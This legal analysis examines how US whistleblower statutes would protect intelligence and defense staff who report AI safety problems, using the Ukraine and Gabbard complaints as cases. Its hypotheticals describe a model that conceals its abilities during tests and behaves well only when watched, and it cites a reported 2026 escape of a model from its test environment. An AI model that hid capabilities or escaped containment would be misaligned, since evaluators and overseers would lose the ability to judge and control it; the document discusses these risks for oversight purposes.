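According to the 1978 Senate report on the original law, the law protects a nuclear engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who makes the general criticism that the agency does too little for the environment. Dyk found the same distinction in later decisions, where the employees who succeeded had pointed either to past harm or to detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon. An Air Force employee reported that sandblasting had made him cough up blood. An employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a plan to put people without the right training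 in charge of safety, and the court found her allegations detailed enough for the Board to hear the case.

The closest precedent for AI testing is *Braga v. Department of the Army* (1992). A designer of body armor reported that real antipersonnel mines were far more powerful than the threat level he had been told to design for, so soldiers wearing the armor could be killed or maimed. The Merit Systems Protection Board protected his report even though he did not base it on an actual injury. An AI tester who shows that an evaluation is much easier than the conditions a model will face could argue for protection on the same grounds.

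Sayidali and colleagues consider the standard well suited to AI because courts have not required a catastrophe. They contrast it with California's SB 53, which protects safety disclosures only where the risk exceeds 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. They are right about the size of the harm, but warnings about advanced AI are usually weaker on likelihood and timing, because the worst outcomes people fear are unprecedented and can't be dated.

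The words "public health or safety" may also exclude some threats to national security. If a model's flaw lets a foreign government copy secret files, for example, a link to public safety may be hard to show. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add national security to the danger test. The definition of urgent concern for intelligence staff already refers to it.

### The definition of urgent concern

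The current definition of an "urgent concern" is in section 3033 of the U.S. Code, *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, and two other statutes have parallel definitions for the CIA and the remaining agencies. False statements to Congress and retaliation for an earlier report both qualify. Most AI safety complaints would instead have to qualify as a "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency". The issue must relate to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, be a matter of national security, and not be "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters".

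The statute does not define "serious or flagrant". In ordinary English, a serious problem has grave consequences and a flagrant one is brazen, and either is enough. Another part of the same section requires the inspector general to report "particularly serious or flagrant" problems to the Director of National Intelligence immediately. The definition of an urgent concern omits "particularly", so such a concern presumably need not be among the worst problems an inspector general sees.

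The nouns that follow are broad. A "problem" or "deficiency" need not be illegal or anyone's fault. This is the most useful language for AI safety in any existing statute, because a model can be defective even when everyone who built it followed the rules.

Congress also did not define "matter of national security." In a classified program that supplies AI to intelligence agencies, a complaint about how well the models work or whether people can control them would almost always qualify. A complaint about overtime pay in the same program probably would not.

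The exclusion of policy differences is the most damaging. The Whistleblower Protection Act also excludes communications about lawful, discretionary policy decisions, but the U.S. Code makes an exception for employees who reasonably believe they are revealing a violation, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger. The definition of urgent concern has no such exception. If Chambers had been an intelligence officer trying to reach Congress through the ICWPA, her opponents could have relied solely on the argument that police staffing was a policy matter.

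Congress excluded only differences of opinion "concerning public policy matters", not all differences of opinion. Whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test is a question of fact, so a careful complainant would describe that behavior and leave out any view on whether the government should use the model, which is a question of policy. But leaders who accept the facts and choose to run the risk have made the kind of decision that the exclusion protects.

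### What the fiscal 2023 law widened

In the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2023, enacted in December 2022, Congress removed two conditions from the definition of an urgent concern. Previously, an urgent concern had to involve classified information, and complaints to the intelligence community's inspector general also had to concern an activity within the responsibility and authority of the Director of National Intelligence.

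The first change matters for AI because agencies mostly adapt commercial models. A flaw in a public model, demonstrated with unclassified tests, can now be an urgent concern if it affects an intelligence activity. The second change is narrower than DeVine suggests in describing it as opening the procedure to activities important to national security generally. The definition still contains the words "intelligence activity", and plenty of national security work is not intelligence.

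An employee who looks up the law may not find the new wording. Four days after the amendment, Congress re-enacted the inspector general statutes as part of title 5, using their text as of October 2021. The section that NSA staff would consult in the U.S. Code, *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*, therefore still contains the requirement of classified information and gives the 2022 change only in a note. PolicyRisk's September 2026 copy, *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, also has the old text. DeVine treats the definitions in all three statutes as equivalent, which is plainly what Congress intended, but a cautious complainant would still quote the note.

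### Five test cases

We can compare an NSA employee with a civil servant doing similar work elsewhere in the Defense Department, assuming for now that the program belongs to the NSA and its work is therefore clearly an intelligence activity.

Skipping an evaluation is a reportable concern if a law or regulation requires the evaluation. For a civil servant, an agency's own rule may be enough, since the Merit Systems Protection Board held in *Rusin v. Department of the Treasury* (2002) that "rule" includes an agency's internal instructions. Skipping a step that appears only in the program's test plan is less certain to count, and if an official with the power to waive the evaluation did so, there is no violation to report. To qualify as an urgent concern, the lapse must also be serious or flagrant. Knowingly skipping the evaluation would probably qualify, but running it a week late would not.

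This category is useful only where binding rules exist, and few cover the safety of government AI. The June 2026 presidential memorandum calls for rigorous testing but doesn't define "rigorous". The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes some firmer proposed duties. The Director of National Intelligence would have to tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before deployment and require labels on AI outputs that inform lethal targeting. Agencies could not use models found to have generated child sexual abuse material unless they added safeguards or the provider fixed the defect. Breaking any of these rules would be reportable, but none of the provisions, as the committee describes them, would stop an agency from deploying a model that had hidden its abilities during a test.

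**A concealed test result.** The strongest of the five cases is one in which managers delete the researcher's retest from the report to the officials who will approve the model. *Federal Scientist Whistleblowing*, a fact sheet from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, explains that since 2012 the Whistleblower Protection Act has covered reports of censorship, defined to include efforts to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". The employee must still reasonably believe that the suppression is misconduct or would lead to misconduct or danger.

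The NSA employee has no such censorship provision. But deliberately hiding a material fact from federal decision makers can be a crime, and it can easily be described as an abuse in the running of an intelligence activity. If the managers willfully kept a material result from Congress, that is an urgent concern, and the employee does not have to show that the model is dangerous or that the problem is serious. The case is less certain if the summary mentions the retest in a footnote and calls it unreliable. An inspector general would then have to decide whether the managers concealed the result or merely disagreed with it.

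**A model may deceive its overseers even though nobody breaks a rule.** This is the researcher's case, and the two employees are in different positions. It probably qualifies as an urgent concern, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test is a serious deficiency in the operation of an intelligence activity, and anyone with access can check the evidence by repeating the experiment.

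The answer under the danger test is uncertain and depends on what the model will do. If it will have access to military networks, the researcher can describe how hidden hacking ability could lead to harm in a few steps, much as the body armor designer could. If it will only summarize documents on an isolated computer, the harm starts to look speculative. Before an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in 2026 and reached another company's systems, a warning about such an escape would have been a prediction. An employee who sees similar behavior now can support a warning by citing that incident, as Chambers cited accidents.

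An employee might report that a colleague sees a 10% chance of the program causing a catastrophe, while its leaders put the chance at 0.1%. If the employee knows only the colleague's figure, the report probably fails the reasonable belief test, because the observer in that test starts from facts and the employee has very few. The case becomes uncertain if the colleague has explained the estimate with test results and a sequence of events that could lead to disaster.

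Courts have set no minimum probability for a reportable danger. The Senate's reactor engineer would surely have been protected for reporting a cooling system with a 10% chance of failure, or much less, even though a 10% risk is "improbable" in the sense that the harm is more likely not to happen. The accidents in *Chambers*, by contrast, were certain. The engineer has an advantage over AI staff because it is widely understood how a reactor overheats.

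A risk analyst would multiply the probability of the catastrophe by the damage. If it would kill a million people, the colleague expects 100,000 deaths on average and the leaders expect 1,000, so even the lower estimate describes a terrible risk. The *Chambers* factors do not clearly allow this kind of multiplication. Likelihood and timing help determine whether a danger is specific, consequences help determine whether it is substantial, and the danger has to be both. A vague forecast may therefore not qualify even when the stakes are enormous, though no court has had to decide the point for a harm on this scale.

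If the colleague reported this as an urgent concern, the leaders would call the whole matter a difference of opinion. The colleague could answer that a probability is a technical estimate, so the exclusion for differences of opinion about public policy doesn't apply. That answer works better against leaders who have ignored the evidence behind the 10% estimate than against leaders who have studied it and decided to proceed.

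**A belief that the program is moving too fast** fails every test because the right pace for a program is a policy question, much like the complaint that the Environmental Protection Agency does too little. The same worry can become reportable if the employee can say what the speed has caused. For example, "We need more testers" is a budget request, but a report that the program cut its test team from four people to two, and that the remaining two then missed a dangerous failure, has nearly the same structure as the parkway statement.

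These distinctions help employees who have access to data and know how to write for lawyers, but do little for someone who has good reason to worry and cannot yet point to a particular failure. People working on a new technology are often in that position.

### Whether an AI program is an "intelligence activity"

The ICWPA may not apply to a program outside the intelligence agencies, partly because of limits on who can use its procedure. The procedure is open to intelligence community staff, people assigned to the community and employees of its contractors. It also covers units that the President has designated for exclusion from the Whistleblower Protection Act, so staff who lose that Act's protection through such a designation can use the ICWPA procedure.

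The other obstacle is the requirement that the complaint concern an "intelligence activity". The *National Security Act of 1947* contains the urgent concern procedure for the intelligence community's inspector general, but the definitions at the front of the Act cover only "intelligence", not "intelligence activity". Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, uses "intelligence activity" for everything that intelligence agencies may do under the order, including research on technical systems. A court or inspector general could adopt that meaning but would not have to.

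On almost any reading, an NSA model that searches intercepted messages is part of an intelligence activity, and an Army model that schedules truck repairs is not. The hard case is a general-purpose model that the Defense or Energy Department trains for many users, including intelligence analysts. The analysts' use of it is intelligence work, but the training might not be, and many safety problems arise during training. The Super Intelligence Force's status is unclear for a similar reason, since the Director of National Intelligence leads it but coordinating federal AI policy is not obviously intelligence work.

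In 2019 the Justice Department concluded that a complaint about President Trump's communications with a foreign leader was not an urgent concern, partly because, as DeVine recounts, those communications were not an "intelligence activity". Congress has since given inspectors general the sole authority within the executive branch to decide whether a concern is urgent, but it did not define "intelligence activity".

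The President, or the Director of National Intelligence together with the head of the department concerned, could settle the matter for a particular program by designating it as part of the intelligence community. A Defense Department civil servant whose program is outside the intelligence community keeps the protection of the Whistleblower Protection Act. This does not always narrow what the employee can report, because the Act's exception for danger can cover a safety warning that also involves a policy dispute.

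A bill now before the Senate could narrow the phrase. Section 609 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would change one word in the 1947 act's definition of intelligence, so that the term "means" foreign intelligence and counterintelligence rather than "includes" them. The section would also confine "national intelligence" to matters involving foreign threats and delete the present references to weapons of mass destruction and to any other matter bearing on national or homeland security.

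The change to "national intelligence" should make little difference, because the definition of urgent concern does not use that term. Entirely domestic problems with an intelligence activity would also remain reportable, such as an American model that deceives its American operators.

The change from "includes" to "means" could matter more. Foreign intelligence is information about foreign governments, organizations and people, and counterintelligence is information and activity directed against foreign spying, sabotage and terrorism. An NSA or CIA program can usually be linked easily to one or the other. The bill would not directly change the definition for complaints to the Defense Department's inspector general, which is in a different statute, though lawyers there might follow the new wording by analogy. Intelligence staff assigned to a general-purpose AI program elsewhere in the government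 would be most exposed. They can now cite the open-ended definition of intelligence to argue that training such a model is an intelligence activity, but section 609 would close that definition.

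## How a classified complaint reaches Congress, and where it can be stopped

An NSA researcher whose report qualifies as an urgent concern can take it to the two intelligence committees of Congress under the ICWPA. If every official involved cooperates, the committees should have the complaint within about three weeks. Otherwise the researcher can go to the committees directly, but must first get instructions from the head of the agency on how to do so securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions, and one employee who chose the direct route in June 2025 was still waiting for instructions in late February 2026.

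### Why Congress created the procedure

Before 1998, an intelligence employee who wanted to give Congress classified information about wrongdoing could ask a manager for permission or go to the committees without it. Few would do either, according to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998), the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the bill. The committee had consulted the agencies' psychologists and asked junior and mid-level officers what would encourage them to report serious problems. The officers feared for their careers and did not want to go against their colleagues. They asked for a protected route through their own agencies' inspectors general.

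Congress also faced a constitutional dispute. For years, managers had discouraged staff from approaching the committees but, as far as the House committee knew, had not punished those who did. In November 1996 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, wrote that Congress could not give lower-ranking officials a right to hand national security information to its members without permission. It argued that the President controls such information as commander in chief and head of the executive branch. The question arose from the case of Richard Nuccio, a State Department official who had told a member of the House committee about a paid CIA informant's links to killings in Guatemala.

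The Senate replied in March 1998 by voting 93 to 1 for a bill requiring the President to tell employees that such disclosures were lawful. The Clinton administration called it unconstitutional and threatened a veto. Porter Goss, the Republican who chaired the House committee, proposed a compromise that would send complaints through an inspector general and the agency head before they reached Congress. His first draft let an agency head block a disclosure in exceptional circumstances. Government witnesses called this power essential, but others called it a surrender of Congress's rights, and Goss removed it. He also changed the bill so that the new procedure would add to the existing ways of reaching Congress instead of replacing them.

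The ICWPA therefore gives agency heads no power to withhold a complaint from Congress, but it did not end the dispute. When President Clinton signed it, he said it did not limit his constitutional authority to control the disclosure of classified information to Congress.

### From filing to the committees

The researcher first files the complaint with an inspector general. NSA staff can use the inspector general of their own agency, the Defense Department or the intelligence community. The NSA's inspector general acts on the Defense Department's behalf in these cases and has seven days to pass the complaint on. DeVine notes that the employee may also tell any member of the intelligence committees that a complaint exists and when it was filed, but not what it contains. This lets someone in Congress track the deadlines.

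The inspector general has 14 days after receiving a complaint to decide whether it appears credible. The House bill would have allowed 60 days. The committee wanted only a limited check, so 14 days may be enough for a complaint that rests on documents. That is a short time for a dispute about an AI model, because the inspector general would need investigators with access to the compartment and someone able to judge whether the researcher's second test was sound, and may have neither on staff.

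If the complaint appears credible, the inspector general sends it to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees and may add comments. An agency head with a conflict of interest must return the complaint to the inspector general, who then sends it through the Director of National Intelligence or, for the Defense Department's intelligence agencies, the Secretary of Defense. DeVine finds this conflict-of-interest rule in the statutes for the CIA and the other agencies but cites no equivalent in the statute for the intelligence community's inspector general.

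The direct route becomes available if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, does not send it on, or sends an inaccurate version. According to the House committee's report, the employee alone decides whether the version was accurate. This helps technical staff because a summary of an AI test can be correct in every sentence and still leave out the condition that made the result alarming.

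An employee who takes this route must give the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact the committees. The employee must then obtain and follow the agency head's security instructions, which might specify a secure room, an approved courier or the committee staff who hold the right clearances. The requirement makes sense because an employee who has never dealt with Congress could easily expose secrets by calling the wrong office. But it also makes the employee depend on the head of the agency the complaint is about.

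The House committee expected employees to be able to give notice and receive direction anonymously. That would be difficult in a small AI program. If only one person reran a test, any description of the second result would identify that person as the complainant.

The inspector general must tell the employee about each step within three days of taking it. Congress barred judicial review of anything the agency head or the inspector general does under the procedure, so the employee cannot ask a court to overturn, for example, a finding that the complaint is not credible. A lawyer could argue that the bar does not cover an agency head who never issues security direction, because that person has taken no "action", but administrative law often counts a failure to act as an action.

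The Director of National Intelligence can also halt an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general in order to protect vital national security interests. The Director must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days, so Congress would at least know that there had been an investigation.

### Ten complaints in ten years

Very few people used the procedure in its first decade. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Whistleblower Law Has Been Used Infrequently* describes a 2009 official count of ten complaints to four inspectors general since January 1999. The inspectors general of the CIA and the Defense Department received four complaints each, and those of the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence received one each.

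The inspectors general judged three of the ten complaints to be urgent and credible, and notified Congress of all three. They found six others not credible, and the published figures do not account for the tenth. None of the offices thought a complainant had acted in bad faith. Three of the complaints alleged retaliation, but investigators found no evidence of it.

It is unclear from these numbers why so few people complained. Some employees probably used ordinary inspector general complaints or spoke to the committees informally, and others may have noticed that the ICWPA did not protect them from punishment. The Federation also reports that in six months, the intelligence community's inspector general heard from 70 intelligence staff, while the Defense Department's hotline received more than 15,000 contacts. The Defense Department is about ten times larger, and intelligence agencies have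 hotlines of their own, so the real difference is smaller than it looks. Still, an AI researcher who filed an urgent concern would be using a procedure that most inspectors general have handled only a few times.

### The 2019 complaint

The best-known urgent concern complaint reached Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's inspector general, in August 2019. An intelligence employee alleged that President Trump had used a July phone call to press Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden. Atkinson decided within the 14-day limit that the complaint was urgent and appeared credible, and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence.

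Maguire did not forward the complaint within seven days. White House lawyers told him that executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential, covered much of it. His office also asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the complaint met the definition of an urgent concern.

On September 3 the office concluded that Maguire had no legal duty to forward the complaint, because the President was not a member of the intelligence community and his communications with a foreign leader were not an intelligence activity. Lawyers could apply the same reasoning to a classified AI program. If the White House ordered an agency to use a model that had failed its tests, a complaint about the agency's testing would be more likely to reach Congress than one about the order.

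Atkinson disagreed with the opinion. The law separately requires the intelligence community's inspector general to inform the intelligence committees of any disagreement with the Director that the two cannot resolve. Under this requirement, he told the House committee on September 9 that an urgent concern complaint existed, without describing it. The committees received the complaint about two weeks later, after the dispute had become front-page news. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump fired Atkinson two months later.

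More than 60 inspectors general signed a letter protesting the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. Congress responded in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2022, which gave inspectors general "sole authority" to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. An agency head can no longer cite the Justice Department's view to justify ignoring an inspector general's decision. But Congress left the bar on judicial review in place, so if an agency head still refuses to forward the complaint, the inspector general can only report the deadlock, as Atkinson did.

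The argument over Atkinson's conduct resumed on April 13, 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, released newly declassified records and accused him of turning the whistleblower process into a political weapon. In *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (2026), her office says that he interviewed only four people, relied on secondhand evidence, never asked for the record of the phone call and ignored the Justice Department. It also says that the complainant, a registered Democrat, did not tell investigators about an earlier contact with Democratic staff of the House committee, and admitted it only in October 2019.

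The last point is a fair criticism of the complainant, because an inspector general judging credibility would want to know about such a contact. The other points are weaker. Atkinson had two weeks to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, and he called his inquiry preliminary. The White House's record of the call, which Trump released that September, showed him asking Zelensky to look into Biden.

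Gabbard's office criticized the inspector general's staff for dropping a requirement of firsthand knowledge from the complaint form, but the ICWPA contains no such requirement. The objection to secondhand evidence would matter most in a compartmented program, where a tester who hears from a colleague in another compartment that engineers have removed a safeguard may have no lawful way to check. Inspectors general who followed Gabbard's criticism would reject the tester's complaint unless the colleague was also willing to come forward.

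### The complaint about Director Gabbard

When Gabbard published this criticism, her own office was in a dispute over a complaint about her. An intelligence employee had filed it with the intelligence community's inspector general in May 2025. According to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026), the complaint alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an intelligence agency lawyer had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the first accusation was against Gabbard and the second against her general counsel's office.

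Tamara Johnson, who then led the inspector general's office, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not tell whether they were credible. The complainant chose to go directly to the committees. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson wrote that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she still could not assess the second. The complainant wanted to go ahead anyway, which the law allows. From June on, the inspector general's office asked Gabbard's office for security direction at least once a month.

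In October 2025 the Senate confirmed Christopher Fox as inspector general. Gabbard's general counsel told him that "complexity in the classification" had contributed to the delay. Fox raised the matter with Gabbard in December. She said she had not known about it and promised to provide the direction as soon as practicable.

The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the complaint's existence on February 2, 2026. That day Fox wrote to the intelligence committees, and his office began showing the complaint to the Gang of Eight (the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee). His staff delivered copies by hand over several days.

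The complainant still had no security direction. On February 24, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, wrote to Gabbard asking her to provide it so that the complainant could meet with the committees. Their letter, in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), also quotes her explanation to Fox that Charles Newman, then her acting general counsel, had never told her she needed to give any direction.

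Gabbard's office publicly defended itself on other grounds, blaming an extensive legal review and the government shutdown, according to the Associated Press. *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026) reports that her press secretary denied any delay, called the complaint baseless, and pointed out that the official who found it not credible had started under President Biden.

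Some of this is plausible. Fox said the intelligence report at the center of the case was the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent concern complaint. That could justify limiting it to a secure room and a few readers, but it hardly explains why nobody told the complainant for eight months how to contact the committees. The shutdown began only in October, almost four months after the complainant chose the direct route. Regardless of what Gabbard knew, the law left the security direction to her, the person named in the complaint, and set no deadline.

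The Gang of Eight also had trouble getting the evidence. When its members asked for the intelligence report, Gabbard's office said it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege". Warner and Himes called this unprecedented and asked whether the President had asserted the privilege himself. They mentioned press reports that the intelligence involved discussions about Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, but said they could not confirm this because the complaint they saw was heavily redacted. They argued that if the reports were true, the privilege could not apply because Kushner was not a senior administration official.

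An AI complaint could meet the same obstacle. The researcher's account of the two tests might reach Congress while the agency kept the test logs. Without the logs, nobody in Congress could tell whether the model had concealed its abilities or the researcher had altered the test poorly.

The delay may have done Congress little harm in this case, since Johnson doubted one allegation and could not assess the other. But Congress created the direct route for complaints that an inspector general does not find credible, and that route is of little use if officials can block it by doing nothing.

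Fox also wrote in his letter that he would probably decide that the same matter was not an urgent concern if it came before him today. The Associated Press reports that lawmakers would then never have received the complaint, because a complaint that is not credible can go directly to Congress only if it is urgent. DeVine, by contrast, argues that Congress wanted employees to be able to reach the committees even if their agency decided that the matter was not urgent. The 1998 committee report supports DeVine, since it describes the employee's right to go directly to Congress as a check on the inspector general.

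The law limits this procedure to employees with "an urgent concern", and inspectors general now have sole authority to decide what qualifies. Congress gave them this authority so that political appointees could not block complaints, but it also lets a single inspector general, whom the President can remove, stop one. In the researcher's case, the inspector general could accept every fact about the hidden abilities and still rule that using the model was a matter of policy, and therefore not an urgent concern.

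### Section 306 and the seven-day limit

The Senate Intelligence Committee has proposed a remedy for the kind of delay the 2025 complainant faced. Section 306 of its intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2027 would let employees contact the committees without security direction if the director concerned had not provided it within seven days of receiving their statement. If this had been the law in June 2025, the complainant could have spoken to the committees that month.

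This section of the bill lifts the employee's obligation once the seven days have passed. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill instead describes the section as requiring inspectors general to give whistleblowers security guidance within seven days, a duty the bill does not impose. Lifting the obligation is probably the better approach, because an official who ignores one deadline may ignore another. But the employee would then have to work out alone how to talk to Congress without breaking the ordinary rules on handling secrets. The sensible first step would be an unclassified call to the committee's security staff to arrange a meeting.

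The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill also leaves out many of the people who might need it. Section 306 amends the statutes for the CIA and for the intelligence community's inspector general, but not section 416 of title 5, which governs complaints through the Defense and Justice Departments. An NSA researcher who filed with the NSA's or the Defense Department's inspector general would still have to wait indefinitely. The researcher could avoid this by filing with the intelligence community's inspector general, who accepts complaints from every intelligence agency, but would have to know the difference before filing.

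Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, welcomed section 306 but pointed out that employees would still have to send the details of their complaints to the director, which some won't do for fear of retaliation. He proposed an amendment to restore whistleblower protections that the committee had included in earlier bills, some of them for five years. The committee rejected it 9 to 8, with every Republican opposed and every Democrat and independent in favor.

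Section 306 is not yet law. The Senate committee approved the bill 14 to 3 on May 20, 2026, but the full Senate has not yet voted on it. The House committee approved its own version in July (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*), so negotiators from the two chambers would have to agree on a final text.

Congress usually passes the intelligence bill as part of a larger one, most often the annual defense bill. The House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a first procedural step toward combining the defense bill with temporary government funding, since current funding runs out on December 11. The two parties still disagreed about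 military spending and limits on operations against Iran (Rosenberg and Rainey 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). If the intelligence bill does not pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Staff outside the intelligence agencies

A Defense Department civil servant whose AI program is outside the intelligence community usually can't use the ICWPA, but may not need it. Section 2302(b)(8)(C) of title 5 protects disclosures to Congress or any of its committees. The employee doesn't have to go through an inspector general, notify the agency head or obtain security direction, and the concern doesn't have to be urgent. The employee only needs a reasonable belief that the information shows one of the problems on the civil service list.

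The clause protects a disclosure of classified information only if "the head of an agency" classified the information. If a court read this strictly, the clause would protect almost no classified disclosures, because agency heads classify very little themselves. They delegate the power to other officials, and most employees who mark a document secret are copying the classification from an earlier document or a guide. A court could reasonably treat a delegated decision as the agency head's own, but an employee who relies on that reading is taking a risk.

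The clause also protects the employee without explaining how to deliver the information. Congressional staff, unlike members, need clearances, and an employee who emails a test report to a member's office has probably mishandled it even if the member was a proper recipient. Intelligence staff have to wait for instructions that may never come, and the law makes no one responsible for giving instructions to other civil servants.

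An older law, now section 7211 of title 5, prohibits interference with federal employees' right to give information to Congress. It provides no remedy of its own, and the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in its 1996 opinion that the law could not override the President's control of national security information.

Contractors' employees are in a weaker position. The statute for civilian agencies' contractors protects reports to members of Congress, but it does not authorize anyone to disclose classified information. An engineer at a national laboratory could safely tell a senator, in unclassified terms, that a safety problem exists and that the department's inspector general has the details.

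Most of these employees are safest taking the classified facts to the inspector general first. The inspector general can then use a separate power to report "particularly serious or flagrant" problems to the agency head, who must send the report to Congress within seven days. But the inspector general decides whether to use that power, and the employee has no right to go directly to Congress if the inspector general declines.

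### Programs that few members know about

Even a complaint that reaches Congress may reach very few people there. By law, the Defense Department must report on its special access programs every year to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, and must notify them 30 days before it starts a new program. When the Secretary of Defense waives ordinary reporting, the information goes only to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. That makes eight people, plus up to four more if the appropriations subcommittees on defense have different leaders. A similar law covers the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency.

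The ICWPA sends complaints to the intelligence committees, so a complaint about a Pentagon AI program could go to members who have never heard of the program. In its August 2026 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee said that barriers between military and intelligence special access programs impede oversight. The committee was discussing space programs, and it said it valued the "one-time read-ins" that let it learn about some of the military ones. If an NSA researcher is assigned to a secret Pentagon AI project, the lawmakers who know about the project might all be on committees that the ICWPA does not mention.

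Officials can also limit which members of the intelligence committees receive a complaint. Another law lets the President limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to the Gang of Eight. The ICWPA has no such limit, but Fox wrote that officials would ordinarily brief only those eight members, and only orally, on intelligence as sensitive as the report in the Gabbard case. In February, Andrew Bakaj, the complainant's lawyer, was still asking for direction on how to reach the full committees.

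Such a small audience is a particular problem for a technical complaint. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then vice chairman of the Senate committee, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter after a briefing on the NSA's secret warrantless surveillance program. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he could not fully evaluate what he had heard because the secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the program continued. A senator who learned that an AI model had hidden its abilities during a test would need to ask someone whether the test was sound, but under the same rules could ask only the officials who had decided to use the model.

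## What protection from retaliation amounts to

An NSA researcher who gets a complaint to Congress can still lose their job over it. The ICWPA did not prohibit retaliation against employees who complained. An employee could report retaliation to the committees as another urgent concern, but no official had to investigate it, and none had the power to reverse it.

Later laws filled much of that gap on paper. But intelligence staff generally can't take a retaliation case to court, and the head of the agency they have accused usually makes the final decision. The protection is weakest for security clearances.

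### How the ban developed

In 2010 Congress banned reprisals against people who complained to the new inspector general of the intelligence community, but as DeVine points out, it gave no standards for applying the ban. The first working system came from Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama signed on October 10, 2012. The directive barred intelligence agencies from retaliating through a person's job or access to classified information, and it set up inspector general investigations and outside review panels.

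Any later president could have revoked the directive. In July 2014, Congress put the directive's main protections into statute and added the intelligence committees and their members, whom Obama had left out, to the list of people an employee could safely tell. It extended the protections to contractors' employees in January 2018. Congress gave the outside panels a statutory basis in December 2019, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, though DeVine credits a 2022 law with doing so.

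The intelligence community's inspector general published a report in March 2021 on harmonizing these laws and procedures, and Congress rewrote several passages a year later. Since then the ban has covered threats as well as completed acts. The 2022 changes also mean that a disclosure does not lose protection just because the employee made it in the normal course of duty. This matters especially to people who test AI models, because reporting bad results is their job and an agency might otherwise argue that a test report is ordinary work and not whistleblowing.

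### A claim, step by step

Suppose the NSA researcher tells the program's director in March that the model concealed its abilities, and repeats this to the agency's inspector general in April. In June the director gives the researcher a poor evaluation and a new assignment with no access to the model.

The researcher first has to show that the law covers both the reports and the punishment. Section 3234 of the U.S. Code counts evaluations, reassignments, pay decisions and any other significant change in duties as "personnel actions". The March conversation counts as a protected report even though the researcher put nothing in writing and the director was responsible for the problem.

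The employee must also link the report to the decision. Under the civil service rules, the report need only have been a contributing factor. An employee can usually establish this by showing that the manager knew about the report and acted soon afterward. Congress wrote no separate test into section 3234 but told the President to enforce the section as consistently as possible with the civil service rules, so the same test should apply.

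The agency can answer that it would have done the same anyway. In a civil service case, it has to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard. DeVine gives a lower one for intelligence staff, a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the agency's account is more likely true than not. But the provision DeVine cites governs only clearances, so the standard for job actions is open to argument. If an investigator thinks there is a 60% chance that the director would have moved the researcher regardless, the agency wins under the lower standard and loses under the higher one.

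Managers in AI programs can give many plausible reasons for reassigning a researcher. Projects end when a better model arrives, and a director can always say that a researcher's skills suit another team. The researcher may need documents from the compartment to disprove such a reason, but the reassignment may have cut off access to them.

If the agency's inspector general finds no retaliation, or the agency head rejects a recommended remedy, the researcher can ask for an external review panel. The intelligence community's inspector general decides whether to convene one, and normally sits on it with two others chosen from the inspectors general of eleven departments and agencies. No panel member may review a decision of their own agency. The panel has 270 days to finish, up from 180 under Obama's directive.

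The agency head has 90 days to give a panel's recommendation "full consideration" and report what action, if any, followed. If no report arrives, the Director of National Intelligence must tell the President. Congress set no consequence for an agency head who replies but declines the recommendation, although the intelligence committees receive the panels' findings and the agencies' responses every year.

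An employee also has to finish the agency's own process before asking for a panel, so an inspector general who never reaches a decision can block the appeal. A CIA officer who sued under the alias James Pars had this problem, according to The Daily Beast's *US Intelligence Shut Downs Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation*. Pars had complained that the chief of a base in a war zone led staff on needless errands through areas under rocket fire. Pars was sent home early with a poor evaluation, and he filed a retaliation complaint in April 2015. When his lawsuit was docketed in December 2016, about 630 days had passed without a ruling, though the limit was 240. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit because nobody can sue under the directive.

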